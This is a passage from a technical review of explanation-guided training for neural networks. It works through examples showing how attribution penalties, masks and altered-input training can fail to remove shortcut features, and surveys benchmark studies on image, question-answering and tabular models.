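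Ordinary training can produce a network that satisfies the constraint and still uses the feature. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, and penalised the gradient with respect to the irrelevant one. The decision boundary ran nearly parallel to the irrelevant feature's axis at the training points but curved overall, so changing that feature could still change the label. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

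Smoothing helps because it limits how much the output can change between data points where the slope is zero. Suppose two such points are a distance h apart and the slope changes by at most M per unit. The slope can then reach at most Mh/2 halfway between them before it must fall back to zero, so the output changes by at most Mh²/4. With h = 1, the output can change by 1 only if M is at least 4. Limiting M to 0.4 allows a change of at most 0.1.

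However, weight decay smooths the network's response to every feature. If the chance of repayment really drops sharply at a certain loan duration, so that the output changes by 1 over a distance of 0.5 and is flat on either side, M has to be at least 16, and a network that satisfies M = 0.4 can't fit the drop.

Heo and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a theorem about Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic models of functions. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much the output changes with the irrelevant feature. As stated, it can't hold for every dataset, because flipping the sign of every label also flips the sign of the change. The argument from M doesn't depend on the theorem.

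Heavy weight decay can also favour the wrong feature. In the synthetic data of *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a stable feature predicted the label perfectly and a shortcut predicted it imperfectly. Because of how the features were scaled, a model with small weights could reach a lower loss by using the shortcut and noise. According to the paper, this is why a larger weight penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. A mask on the shortcut would counteract this, but only if someone knows about the shortcut.

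### Hidden by correlation

Now suppose that savings (x₁) and credit history (x₂) are equal for every applicant in the records, and the network computes

f = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)².

The gradient for x₂ is −2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero on every record. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) also miss the dependence on x₂ this time, because the path to (1, 1) stays on the line where the two features are equal. They give x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of 0. But f(1, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 2, so an applicant with savings and no credit history gets twice the score of one who has both.

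Expected gradients don't detect this either, because every baseline from the records lies on the same line. SHAP evaluates combinations that don't appear in the records, but it also gives x₂ a score of zero. With (0, 0) as the background, setting x₂ to 1 before x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1, and setting it to 1 after x₁ lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the two effects average to zero.

Checking a gradient penalty with a different attribution method is therefore useful but not conclusive. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that the effects of training on gradient attributions carried over most reliably to closely related gradient methods, and less reliably to methods that perturb the input or fit a local model. If a feature reappears in SHAP after a gradient penalty, the network may still be using it. In this example, though, the feature gets little or no attribution from any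 method, even though the network still uses it.

The example also shows a limit of cross-network consistency. A second network that computes only x₁ has the same outputs and attributions as f on every record, yet only f responds to credit history. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) makes the same general point about images and their transformed copies, whose attribution maps can agree even when the predictions don't rely on corresponding evidence.

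Detecting the reliance requires changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed. We can't tell from the records what the output should be after that change, but we can infer it from the mask. If credit history is irrelevant, the output at (1, 0) should be the same as at (1, 1).

### Confidence can lower the penalty

A network can lower a penalty on the log-probability's gradient just by becoming more confident, so the penalty can even favour greater reliance on a shortcut. In a logistic model with score wx, where the shortcut x is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability with respect to x has magnitude (1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the correct class and w is positive. For an example with x = 1, this is 0.24 when w = 2 and 0.015 when w = 6. If the penalty is the square of this gradient, it is more than 250 times smaller for the second model, even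 though that model's score is three times as sensitive to the shortcut.

The gradient is largest at about w = 1.28. Above that value, raising w lowers both the cross-entropy and the penalty, so training strengthens the shortcut no matter how large λ is.

This happens only if the shortcut is almost always right. When the shortcut points to the wrong class, p is close to 0 and the gradient is close to w. If the shortcut is wrong for 5% of the training examples, the average squared gradient is 0.21 for w = 2 and 1.79 for w = 6, so the more sensitive model again has the larger penalty. The penalty on the log-probability is therefore least effective when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, which is when a mask is most needed.

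Differentiating another quantity avoids the problem:

| Quantity differentiated | Size of gradient at x = 1, w = 2 | Size of gradient at x = 1, w = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Log-probability of the correct class | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Sum of log-probabilities over both classes | 1.52 | 5.97 |
| Raw score | 2 | 6 |

Only the last two grow with w, and the sum, which Ross and colleagues used, still vanishes for borderline cases.

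With more than two classes, the penalty's effect also depends on which class scores it covers. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) points out that penalising the gradient for the labelled class misses features that affect only the other classes. Suppose three classes have the scores 3, x and −x, and the first is correct. The first score doesn't depend on x, so its gradient is zero. At x = 0, the gradients of the first class's log-probability and of the summed log-probabilities are also zero, because the effects of x on the other two classes cancel. But at x = 4 the network predicts the second class. Penalising the gradient of each score separately would detect x. Subtracting the average score from each score first would keep the penalty from counting changes that shift all scores equally, which don't affect the probabilities.

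### Shortcuts that the mask misses

A network can also replace the marked feature with an unmarked one that carries the same information. Suppose savings, credit history and owning a credit card are identical in the records, and the last two are both shortcuts. A squared penalty on the weights gives each feature a weight of 1/3. If a mask then removes credit history, savings and owning a credit card each get a weight of 1/2, so the network relies more on the remaining shortcut.

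The zero attribution for credit history is faithful, because changing that feature alone does not affect the output. But people without a credit history usually don't have a credit card either, and changing both features lowers the output by 1/2. The mask only reduced the combined weight of the two shortcuts from 2/3 to 1/2.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse the case where nobody knows which extracted features are shortcuts and which cause the label. They show that an absolute-value penalty can move all the weight from a cause to a perfectly correlated shortcut. They claim that a squared penalty always reduces the shortcut's weight, although it also shrinks the weights of causal features.

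The claim that a squared penalty shrinks every feature's weight is false in general. Suppose the label equals a causal feature, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature, both with unit variance. Without a penalty, a linear model gives the causal feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With a squared penalty whose coefficient is 0.1, the weights are 0.725 and 0.225, so the penalty has introduced reliance on the shortcut. The proof of this claim shows shrinkage along certain combinations of features, which doesn't imply that each feature's own weight shrinks. Mask penalties are often combined with weight decay, which is a squared penalty, so a shortcut outside the mask can gain weight.

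Removing one shortcut can cause errors even if the network doesn't shift weight to another shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies a model in which each feature votes for a class, with a strength equal to the log-odds that it matches the label. Suppose a bird's shape matches the label in 90% of images (strength 2.2), and the background and a watermark each match it in 95% (strength 2.9). In an image where only the watermark is misleading, the total for the correct class is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, so the model predicts correctly. Removing the background's vote lowers the total to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, which makes the prediction wrong.

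The network's response to the watermark hasn't changed, but the background no longer compensates for it. Images in which both shortcuts mislead still benefit, because their total rises by 2.9. Alavi saw this pattern in photographs of birds. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark misled from 97.3% to 93.5%.

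A test that changes one feature at a time and checks the label can also miss shortcuts when the network uses several. If the relevant feature and three shortcuts each add 1 to the score, reversing one shortcut lowers the score from 4 to 2 and leaves the label the same. Reversing all three lowers it to −2 and changes the label. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, checking for changed labels found none in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the score found all eight.

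The best remedy is a more complete mask, but nobody can be sure that a mask is complete. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the usual tests, which show that a network avoids a known shortcut but not that it uses relevant features.

### Constraining a region instead of a point

For features that a person has marked, the constraint can cover inputs that are not in the data. Ghitu and colleagues do this by penalizing the largest gradient near each example. With a radius of 0.5, their penalty detects a slope of 1.5 in the cubic and a slope of 1 in x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)².

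Both the radius and the quantity that the penalty differentiates matter. If that quantity is the log-probability, a confident network can have small gradients throughout a small region.

### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues constrain the predictions directly. They change the marked features, keep the label, and require the network to predict it anyway. Their loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ξ), y),

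where m is the mask, α is the weight of the second term, and the maximum is over all changes ξ of at most κ in each feature.

This loss detects all three of the worked examples if κ is large enough. With squared error and a correct prediction on the original input:

- For the cubic, changing x from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1 while the target stays at 0, so the added loss is at least 1.
- For the correlated features, changing (1, 1) to (1, 0) moves the output from 1 to 2, which also gives a loss of at least 1.

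For the logistic model, changing x from 1 to −1 gives a cross-entropy of 2.1 for w = 2 and 6.0 for w = 6. The more sensitive model now has the larger loss, as it should.

The guarantee doesn't require a smooth network. If two inputs differ only in marked features and share a label, and the network's squared error on each is at most φ, its outputs differ by at most 2√φ, or 0.2 when φ = 0.01. Heo and colleagues prove a related bound that shrinks as training covers more of the possible values of the irrelevant feature. Both results depend on low loss for the altered inputs, which training may not achieve.

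Low reliance on a feature doesn't guarantee consistent attributions, because small, rapid fluctuations in the output can still produce large gradients. A team that wants both needs to constrain the gradient as well as the output.

In 2023, Heo and colleagues compared a gradient penalty with training on altered inputs using interval bounds, on a version of Decoy MNIST in which half of every image was irrelevant. The median gradient in the irrelevant half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with altered inputs, but relative to the gradient in the relevant half, it was 0.26 and 0.05 respectively. The penalty had shrunk the network's response to the whole image, including the digit. Combining the two methods raised worst-group accuracy to 95%, from less than 50% with either alone. In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues' interval-bounded gradient penalty beat this combination by six to eight percentage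 points on three image datasets and by less than one point on a fourth.

### What altered inputs cost

Random changes to many features can cancel out. Heo and colleagues consider D irrelevant features that all equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent random noise to each irrelevant feature. The irrelevant features then have a combined weight of D/(D + K). For K = 10, this is 0.09 when D = 1 and 0.90 when D = 90, because averaging 90 noisy copies removes almost all the noise.

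The result applies to independent random changes. A worst-case change would move all the copies in the same direction, so the noise wouldn't cancel, but such a change is hard to find in a deep network. Replacing the whole marked region at once, for example with the background of another photograph, also prevents the cancellation.

Replacing a region with realistic content requires knowledge of the task. Ross and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer gradient penalties, which don't need rules for altering each kind of data. An automatic editor may also change something relevant, such as part of the bird, while the label stays the same.

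Alavi calculates how many such mistakes training can tolerate in his voting model. Suppose the relevant feature matches the label in 95% of the original images. If the edits cover every shortcut, up to half of them can damage the relevant feature. If the mask misses one shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, the limit falls to 5.6%, because at that rate the relevant feature also matches the label in 90% of the training images. Unequal class sizes lower the limit further. For one set of bird photographs, Alavi first predicted a limit of 10%, then revised it to 3% after performance broke down at a lower error rate than expected.

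Searching for the worst change is slow because, with ten search steps, each training update needs about twelve forward and backward passes instead of one. Interval bounds need much less computation, but they get looser as networks get deeper, and Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than four layers.

Interval bounds can also penalise a network that doesn't rely on the marked feature. The earlier network computes x₁ + x₂ in one hidden unit and x₂ in another, then subtracts the second from the first. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ anywhere from 0 to 1, the output is always 1. Interval arithmetic gives the first unit a range of 1 to 2 and the second a range of 0 to 1. Because it treats the units as if they varied independently, it gives the output a range of 0 to 2. Minimising the bound would push training towards a network that doesn't compute x₂. Unlike a penalty on gradients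 or SHAP values, this constraint depends on the internal computation as well as on the function the network computes.

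## Experiments on whether constrained networks use different features

A network can satisfy an explanation penalty and still use the penalised feature, so researchers have to test separately whether it relies on that feature, by changing the inputs and measuring the effect on the predictions. Attribution penalties usually move attributions towards the evidence a person marked, but in these tests they have reduced reliance on shortcuts much less consistently.

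### How to test reliance

Suppose a network classifies pictures of clothes, and a coloured square in the corner of each training image usually matches the label. Four tests help to show whether training has made the network rely on the clothes:

- Break the correlation by giving the test images squares of random colours. A network that relies on the square then loses accuracy.
- Show the network only the clothes, or only the square, and compare its accuracy on the two.
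- Remove pixels in order of their attribution scores. If the attribution is faithful, removing the highest-scoring pixels changes the prediction soonest.
- Compute attributions with a method that the training did not use. If only the penalised attribution has improved, the network may not have changed much.

Breaking the correlation and separating the evidence both test which features the network uses. A network that relies entirely on the square can still pass the pixel-removal test, because that test evaluates the attribution.

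Another test adds the shortcut instead of removing it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the shortcut to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that the shortcut indicated. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as not relying on it if it happened less than 10% of the time. Attributions did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of network. They often missed the shortcut when it was a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the network did not use.

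*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a finer check that varies the share of training images containing the shortcut from 0 to 100% in eleven steps. The paper's method scores concepts instead of pixels, and the size of its attributions tracked the measured reliance on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets. None of three variants of a competing method tracked reliance on both datasets.

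### A benchmark with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel applied all four tests to the same networks in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, varying the size, angle and position of each item, and trained networks to recognise the item among ten classes. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
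- a background photograph from a particular CIFAR-10 class
- a colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set had the same proportion of matches as the training set. In the other, the shortcut was random, so it matched the label 10% of the time. If the shortcut matched 95% of the training labels, a network that used only the shortcut would be right on 95% of the first test set and 10% of the second.

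The networks were a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a ViT-B/16, a transformer already trained on ImageNet. The outline of the clothing served as the rationale mask. Dembinsky and colleagues took four additions to the loss from *VisFIS*, a method that Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) developed for answering questions about images:

| Objective | What it asks of the network |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Predict the label from the object alone, on a uniform background |
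| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when the object is covered |
| Invariance | Have no attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | Have an attribution map that matches the object's outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images the network trains on. Invariance and Alignment constrain its attributions, which here are the input gradients. These last two first divide the gradients by their total size, so the network can't satisfy them just by shrinking its gradients.

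### Accuracy and attributions improved under different objectives

Without guidance, the networks used the shortcuts. The more often a shortcut matched the label, the more accurate they were when it continued to match and the less accurate they were when it was random. When the shortcut was a coloured square, the unguided ResNet18 did better on the square alone than on the clothes alone at every strength of correlation.

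Sufficiency raised accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, whereas Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6. But Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothes by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it only modestly. Uncertainty rarely improved either measure. Comparing the methods only by how much attribution fell on the clothes would therefore have favored the ones that did less to correct the network.

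The gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest. On images without a shortcut, none of the objectives improved accuracy noticeably. Accuracy often fell on the test set in which the shortcut still matched the label, as expected when a network relies less on a helpful shortcut. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined, but Dembinsky and colleagues set each objective's weight separately and may have missed a better combination.

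The colour cast was the hardest shortcut to remove. Training on images of the clothes alone removes a square or a background, which lies outside the clothes, but leaves a colour cast because it also tints them. Penalising attribution outside the clothes' outline has the same weakness, because the network can still use the colour of pixels inside it.

Sufficiency also produced the clearest shift from the shortcut to the object when the network was shown each separately. However, that test favours Sufficiency, because the object-only test images have the same uniform background as the ones it trains on. Ying and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on similar images matters a great deal. In one, accuracy on inputs that contained only the relevant regions was 48.8% with ordinary training and 76.9% after training on such inputs. Hiding random regions during training, without any human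 annotation, raised it to 73.6%, so most of the gain came from exposure to incomplete inputs. Accuracy with random shortcuts is better evidence that Sufficiency changed what the networks relied on, because those test images are complete.

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad improved about as much as the input gradients did, but SHAP, LIME and occlusion improved less. Occlusion covers part of an image and records the change in the output. If a network had fully switched from the square to the clothes, covering each should have shown the switch clearly. The weaker improvement suggests that some of the gain was only a change in the slope around each image. But these methods are also coarser. Occlusion covered 12 × 12 pixels at a time, so some of its attribution would fall outside the clothes even if the network used only the clothes.

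### Why a network that uses a shortcut can have faithful attributions

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels in two orders, once from the highest attribution score to the lowest and once from the lowest to the highest. After step i, let Mᵢ be 1 if the network still makes its original prediction in the highest-first order and 0 if not, and let Lᵢ be the same for the lowest-first order. With n steps, the score is

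DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³.

The score is high if the prediction changes early in the highest-first order and late in the lowest-first order. The cubed factor gives the early steps more weight.

For example, suppose an image is divided into four parts: the square, the clothes and two pieces of background. If the network uses only the square, its prediction changes as soon as the square disappears. The four steps then have weights of 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

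| Order of the attribution scores | DDS |
|---|---|
| Square, clothes, background, background | 1.55 |
| Clothes, square, background, background | 0.42 |
| Clothes, background, background, square | −1.55 |

The attribution that ranks the square first gets the highest score because it correctly shows what the network uses. It is also the least plausible, since a person would have marked the clothes. If training moved the clothes to the top of the ranking without changing what the network uses, the attribution would become more plausible but less faithful.

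When the square matched the label in 95% of training images, training the ResNet18 with all four objectives raised its accuracy on images with random squares. It also did better on the clothes alone and worse on the square alone, and its attributions shifted towards the clothes. But the faithfulness score fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the attributions shifted towards the clothes more than the network's reliance on them did.

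Alternatively, evidence from the clothes may be harder to remove. Suppose a network relies only on the clothes, which now fill two of the four parts, and can recognise them from either part. An attribution that ranks both parts first is completely faithful, but removing one of them leaves the prediction unchanged, and the DDS is only 0.55. A small square can disappear in one step, so a network that uses it can score higher for that reason alone. The DDS is therefore better suited to comparing two attributions for one network than to comparing two networks.

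Overall, faithfulness did not track accuracy or plausibility. For the ResNet18, Invariance and Alignment raised faithfulness scores in some settings, mainly for gradient methods, while Sufficiency often lowered them. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, Sufficiency improved accuracy and made the model rely more on the clothes, but faithfulness scores fell for all six explanation methods. The ViT started with lower scores in several settings and improved more often, but the objectives again had no consistent ranking.

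### Limits of the benchmark

The images are artificial, and their shortcuts are simpler than most in medical or financial data. Invariance and Alignment used only input gradients during training, so penalties on other attributions might do better.

The choice of λ also favoured the guided networks. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values for each objective and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. They reported the gains on the same images. If λ had no effect and the five results differed only by chance, the best would be about 1.2 standard deviations above their average. This matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8. Choosing λ this way also requires knowing about the shortcut.

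For each setting, the study trained five networks from different seeds but reported only the median of their scores. It did not compare the five networks' attributions with each other, so the results do not show whether they agree.

### Whether the annotations matter

A network trained with human annotations may become more accurate for reasons other than the annotations. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about photographs. Such networks often guess from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, how common each answer is changes between training and test, so that guessing fails.

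Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points. HINT trains the network so that its sensitivity to image regions follows the order in which people ranked them. SCR penalises the network if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human annotations with reversed scores (high for irrelevant regions) or random ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

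| Annotations | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, new in each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Test accuracy hardly depended on which regions the annotations marked. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the added loss works by making the network rely less on how common each answer was in training. This would explain why training accuracy fell. On a dataset where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, accuracy on new images also fell, from 64.4% to 61.3% with relevant annotations. They then tried a penalty that uses no annotations and pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. With this penalty applied to 1%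 of the training data, the network reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

The networks probably relied less on the question, but not because their attributions pointed to the right regions. Relevant annotations improved the attributions more than irrelevant or random ones did, but the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

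*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are unfair because, for many questions, the network's input lacks the relevant object. Regions are also usually matched to annotations by position alone. On GQA, another question-answering dataset, this marks 5.4 objects per question as relevant, whereas matching by meaning marks 2.6. Such errors could explain why correct annotations did no better than random ones, but not why random annotations raised accuracy by eight points.

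Ying and colleagues ran the same kind of control in 2022, and their method passed. The table shows percent accuracy on test questions with changed answer frequencies.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS, human annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

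VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets when the annotations were random, so its gains depended on what the annotations marked. In the same experiments, training with the losses from HINT and SCR gained at most about one point over ordinary training.

Used alone on CLEVR-XAI, Alignment raised accuracy under the shift by 4.8 points, compared with 4.1 for Sufficiency, 2.1 for Invariance and 1.5 for Uncertainty. But in Dembinsky and colleagues' later experiment, Sufficiency was clearly better than Alignment. Differences between the tasks could explain the change in ranking. The question-answering networks receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so an annotation can single out a whole object. Their main shortcut was also in the question rather than the image, so any training that made them use the image more could have helped.

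### When attributions improve but accuracy does not

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether plausible attributions are linked to good generalisation in chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the healthy patients in the training data came from one source while 90% of the sick ones came from another. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken indicated the label 90% of the time. The test data reversed both correlations.

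They compared five ways of using the masks. *Shuffling* trains the network on images whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled. *ActDiff* penalises the difference between the network's hidden activations for an image and for its shuffled copy, while the *adversarial* method trains the network so that a second network can't use those activations to distinguish the image from the copy. *GradMask* takes the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores and penalises it outside the mask. *RRR* is the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

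The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random scoring would give 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the highest input gradients, divided by the total area they cover. All figures are averages over ten networks.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
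|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the highest AUC, although its overlap was slightly lower than with ordinary training. GradMask had the highest overlap, but its AUC was no better than chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. Shuffling had the highest AUC but did not improve the overlap.

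In artificial images where a small box in one corner was the shortcut, networks with better attributions did generalise better. The X-ray results probably differ because a mask marks only a location. The direction of an X-ray changes the look of the whole chest, so a network can recognise it from the lungs alone. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a shortcut inside the mask. Like Dembinsky and colleagues, they had validation data that also reversed the correlation, which most users lack.

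Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between plausibility and accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between attributions and human annotations was 0.29 with ordinary training and 0.37 with Alignment alone. Training with all four objectives gave the highest accuracy but a correlation of only 0.23.

For individual predictions, more plausible attributions were associated with higher accuracy when the attributions were faithful. Among predictions with the most faithful attributions, about 90% were right when the attribution was most plausible and about 12.5% when it was least plausible. When faithfulness was low, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. This fits the idea that the networks were right when they used the relevant objects, but doesn't prove it, because questions that are easy to answer may also be easy to explain.

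Ying and colleagues also checked whether tests with hidden regions predict a network's accuracy when answer frequencies change. Ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy under the change. Adding three hidden-region tests, including accuracy on the relevant regions alone, did not improve the prediction (0.85). A network that passes these tests won't necessarily stay accurate in new conditions, so testing it directly with changed answer frequencies is more informative.

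### Evidence that attribution penalties can change reliance

The clearest positive result comes from Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They trained networks on photographs of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds always matched the bird. A network could therefore learn to use either the bird or the background, and the labels did not indicate which was intended. For 1% of the images, they supplied a box around the bird and rewarded the network for having a larger share of its positive attribution inside the box.

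They then reversed the experiment, training the network to recognise the background and rewarding attribution outside the box. Because bird and background always matched in training, the images and the two groups stayed the same, and only the rewarded region changed. Test images of water birds on land show which feature a network uses, since it answers "water" if it relies on the bird and "land" if it relies on the background.

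| Training | Water birds on land classified as "water" |
|---|---|
| Attribution rewarded outside the box | 37.2% |
| Ordinary | 43.4% |
| Attribution rewarded inside the box | 56.1% |

The reward moved the predictions in the intended direction both times, so it must have changed what the networks relied on. A general regularising effect, like the one Shrestha and colleagues found, would not push the predictions in opposite directions. But even when the reward favoured attribution inside the box, the networks followed the background on 44% of these images.

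These networks were B-cos models, whose built-in attributions add up exactly to the output. This may have made the reward more effective, since such a network can't change its attributions without changing how the regions contribute to its score.

When there was no shift between training and test data, Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between accuracy and keeping attributions on the object. On photographs of everyday objects, boxes for just 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by 0.3 points. Ignoring the background did not help because it was still useful in the test images. In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues tested a worst-case penalty on data with shortcuts, and networks trained with it made 20% fewer errors than those trained with earlier guidance methods.

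### Testing differences within a Rashomon set

The experiments so far compare guided networks with unguided ones. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) instead test whether differences in attributions between equally accurate models correspond to differences in the features they rely on. *Metamorphic testing*, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown, checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change.

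They trained 85 models of six types on two tabular datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines. They computed SHAP and LIME attributions for 50 test inputs, shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and checked five relations. The table shows the percentage of checks in which each relation failed.

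| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76 | 72 | 66 | – |
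| Shifting a feature with a very low score changes little | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| The responses to the top two features are in the same ratio as their scores | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

The third relation matters most for cross-network consistency. If savings rank first for network A and credit history for network B, then raising savings should change A's output more than B's, and raising credit history should change B's more than A's. If attributions were unrelated to sensitivity, each prediction would hold about half the time and both would hold about a quarter of the time, so the relation would fail in about 75% of cases. The observed failure rates are close to this. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences in attributions between equally accurate models often come from the explainer rather than the models.

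That conclusion may be too strong, because the relation can fail even when the attributions are exact. Suppose model A gives savings a weight of 0.52 and credit history 0.50, model B gives them 0.53 and 0.54, and both features are one unit above their averages. The exact SHAP values then equal the weights, so savings rank first for A and credit history ranks first for B. But B responds more to both features, so the relation fails. Near-ties like this are probably common among models with similar errors.

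The top feature also rarely differed between two models. With SHAP, it differed in 10 to 12% of comparisons. With LIME, it differed in 3% of comparisons on the housing data and almost none on the wine data. LIME may have correctly identified a dominant feature, or it may have missed differences between the models. A training method evaluated with LIME could therefore appear to make networks consistent even if it had no effect.

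Neither Rashomon set contained a neural network, because those in the original pool were not accurate enough. No study appears to have applied these relations to networks trained with an explanation penalty. If the penalty made the networks' attributions more alike but their responses to the same shifts differed as much as without it, it would have changed the attributions without making the networks rely on more similar features. The shifts would have to include combinations missing from the training data, such as high savings with no credit history.
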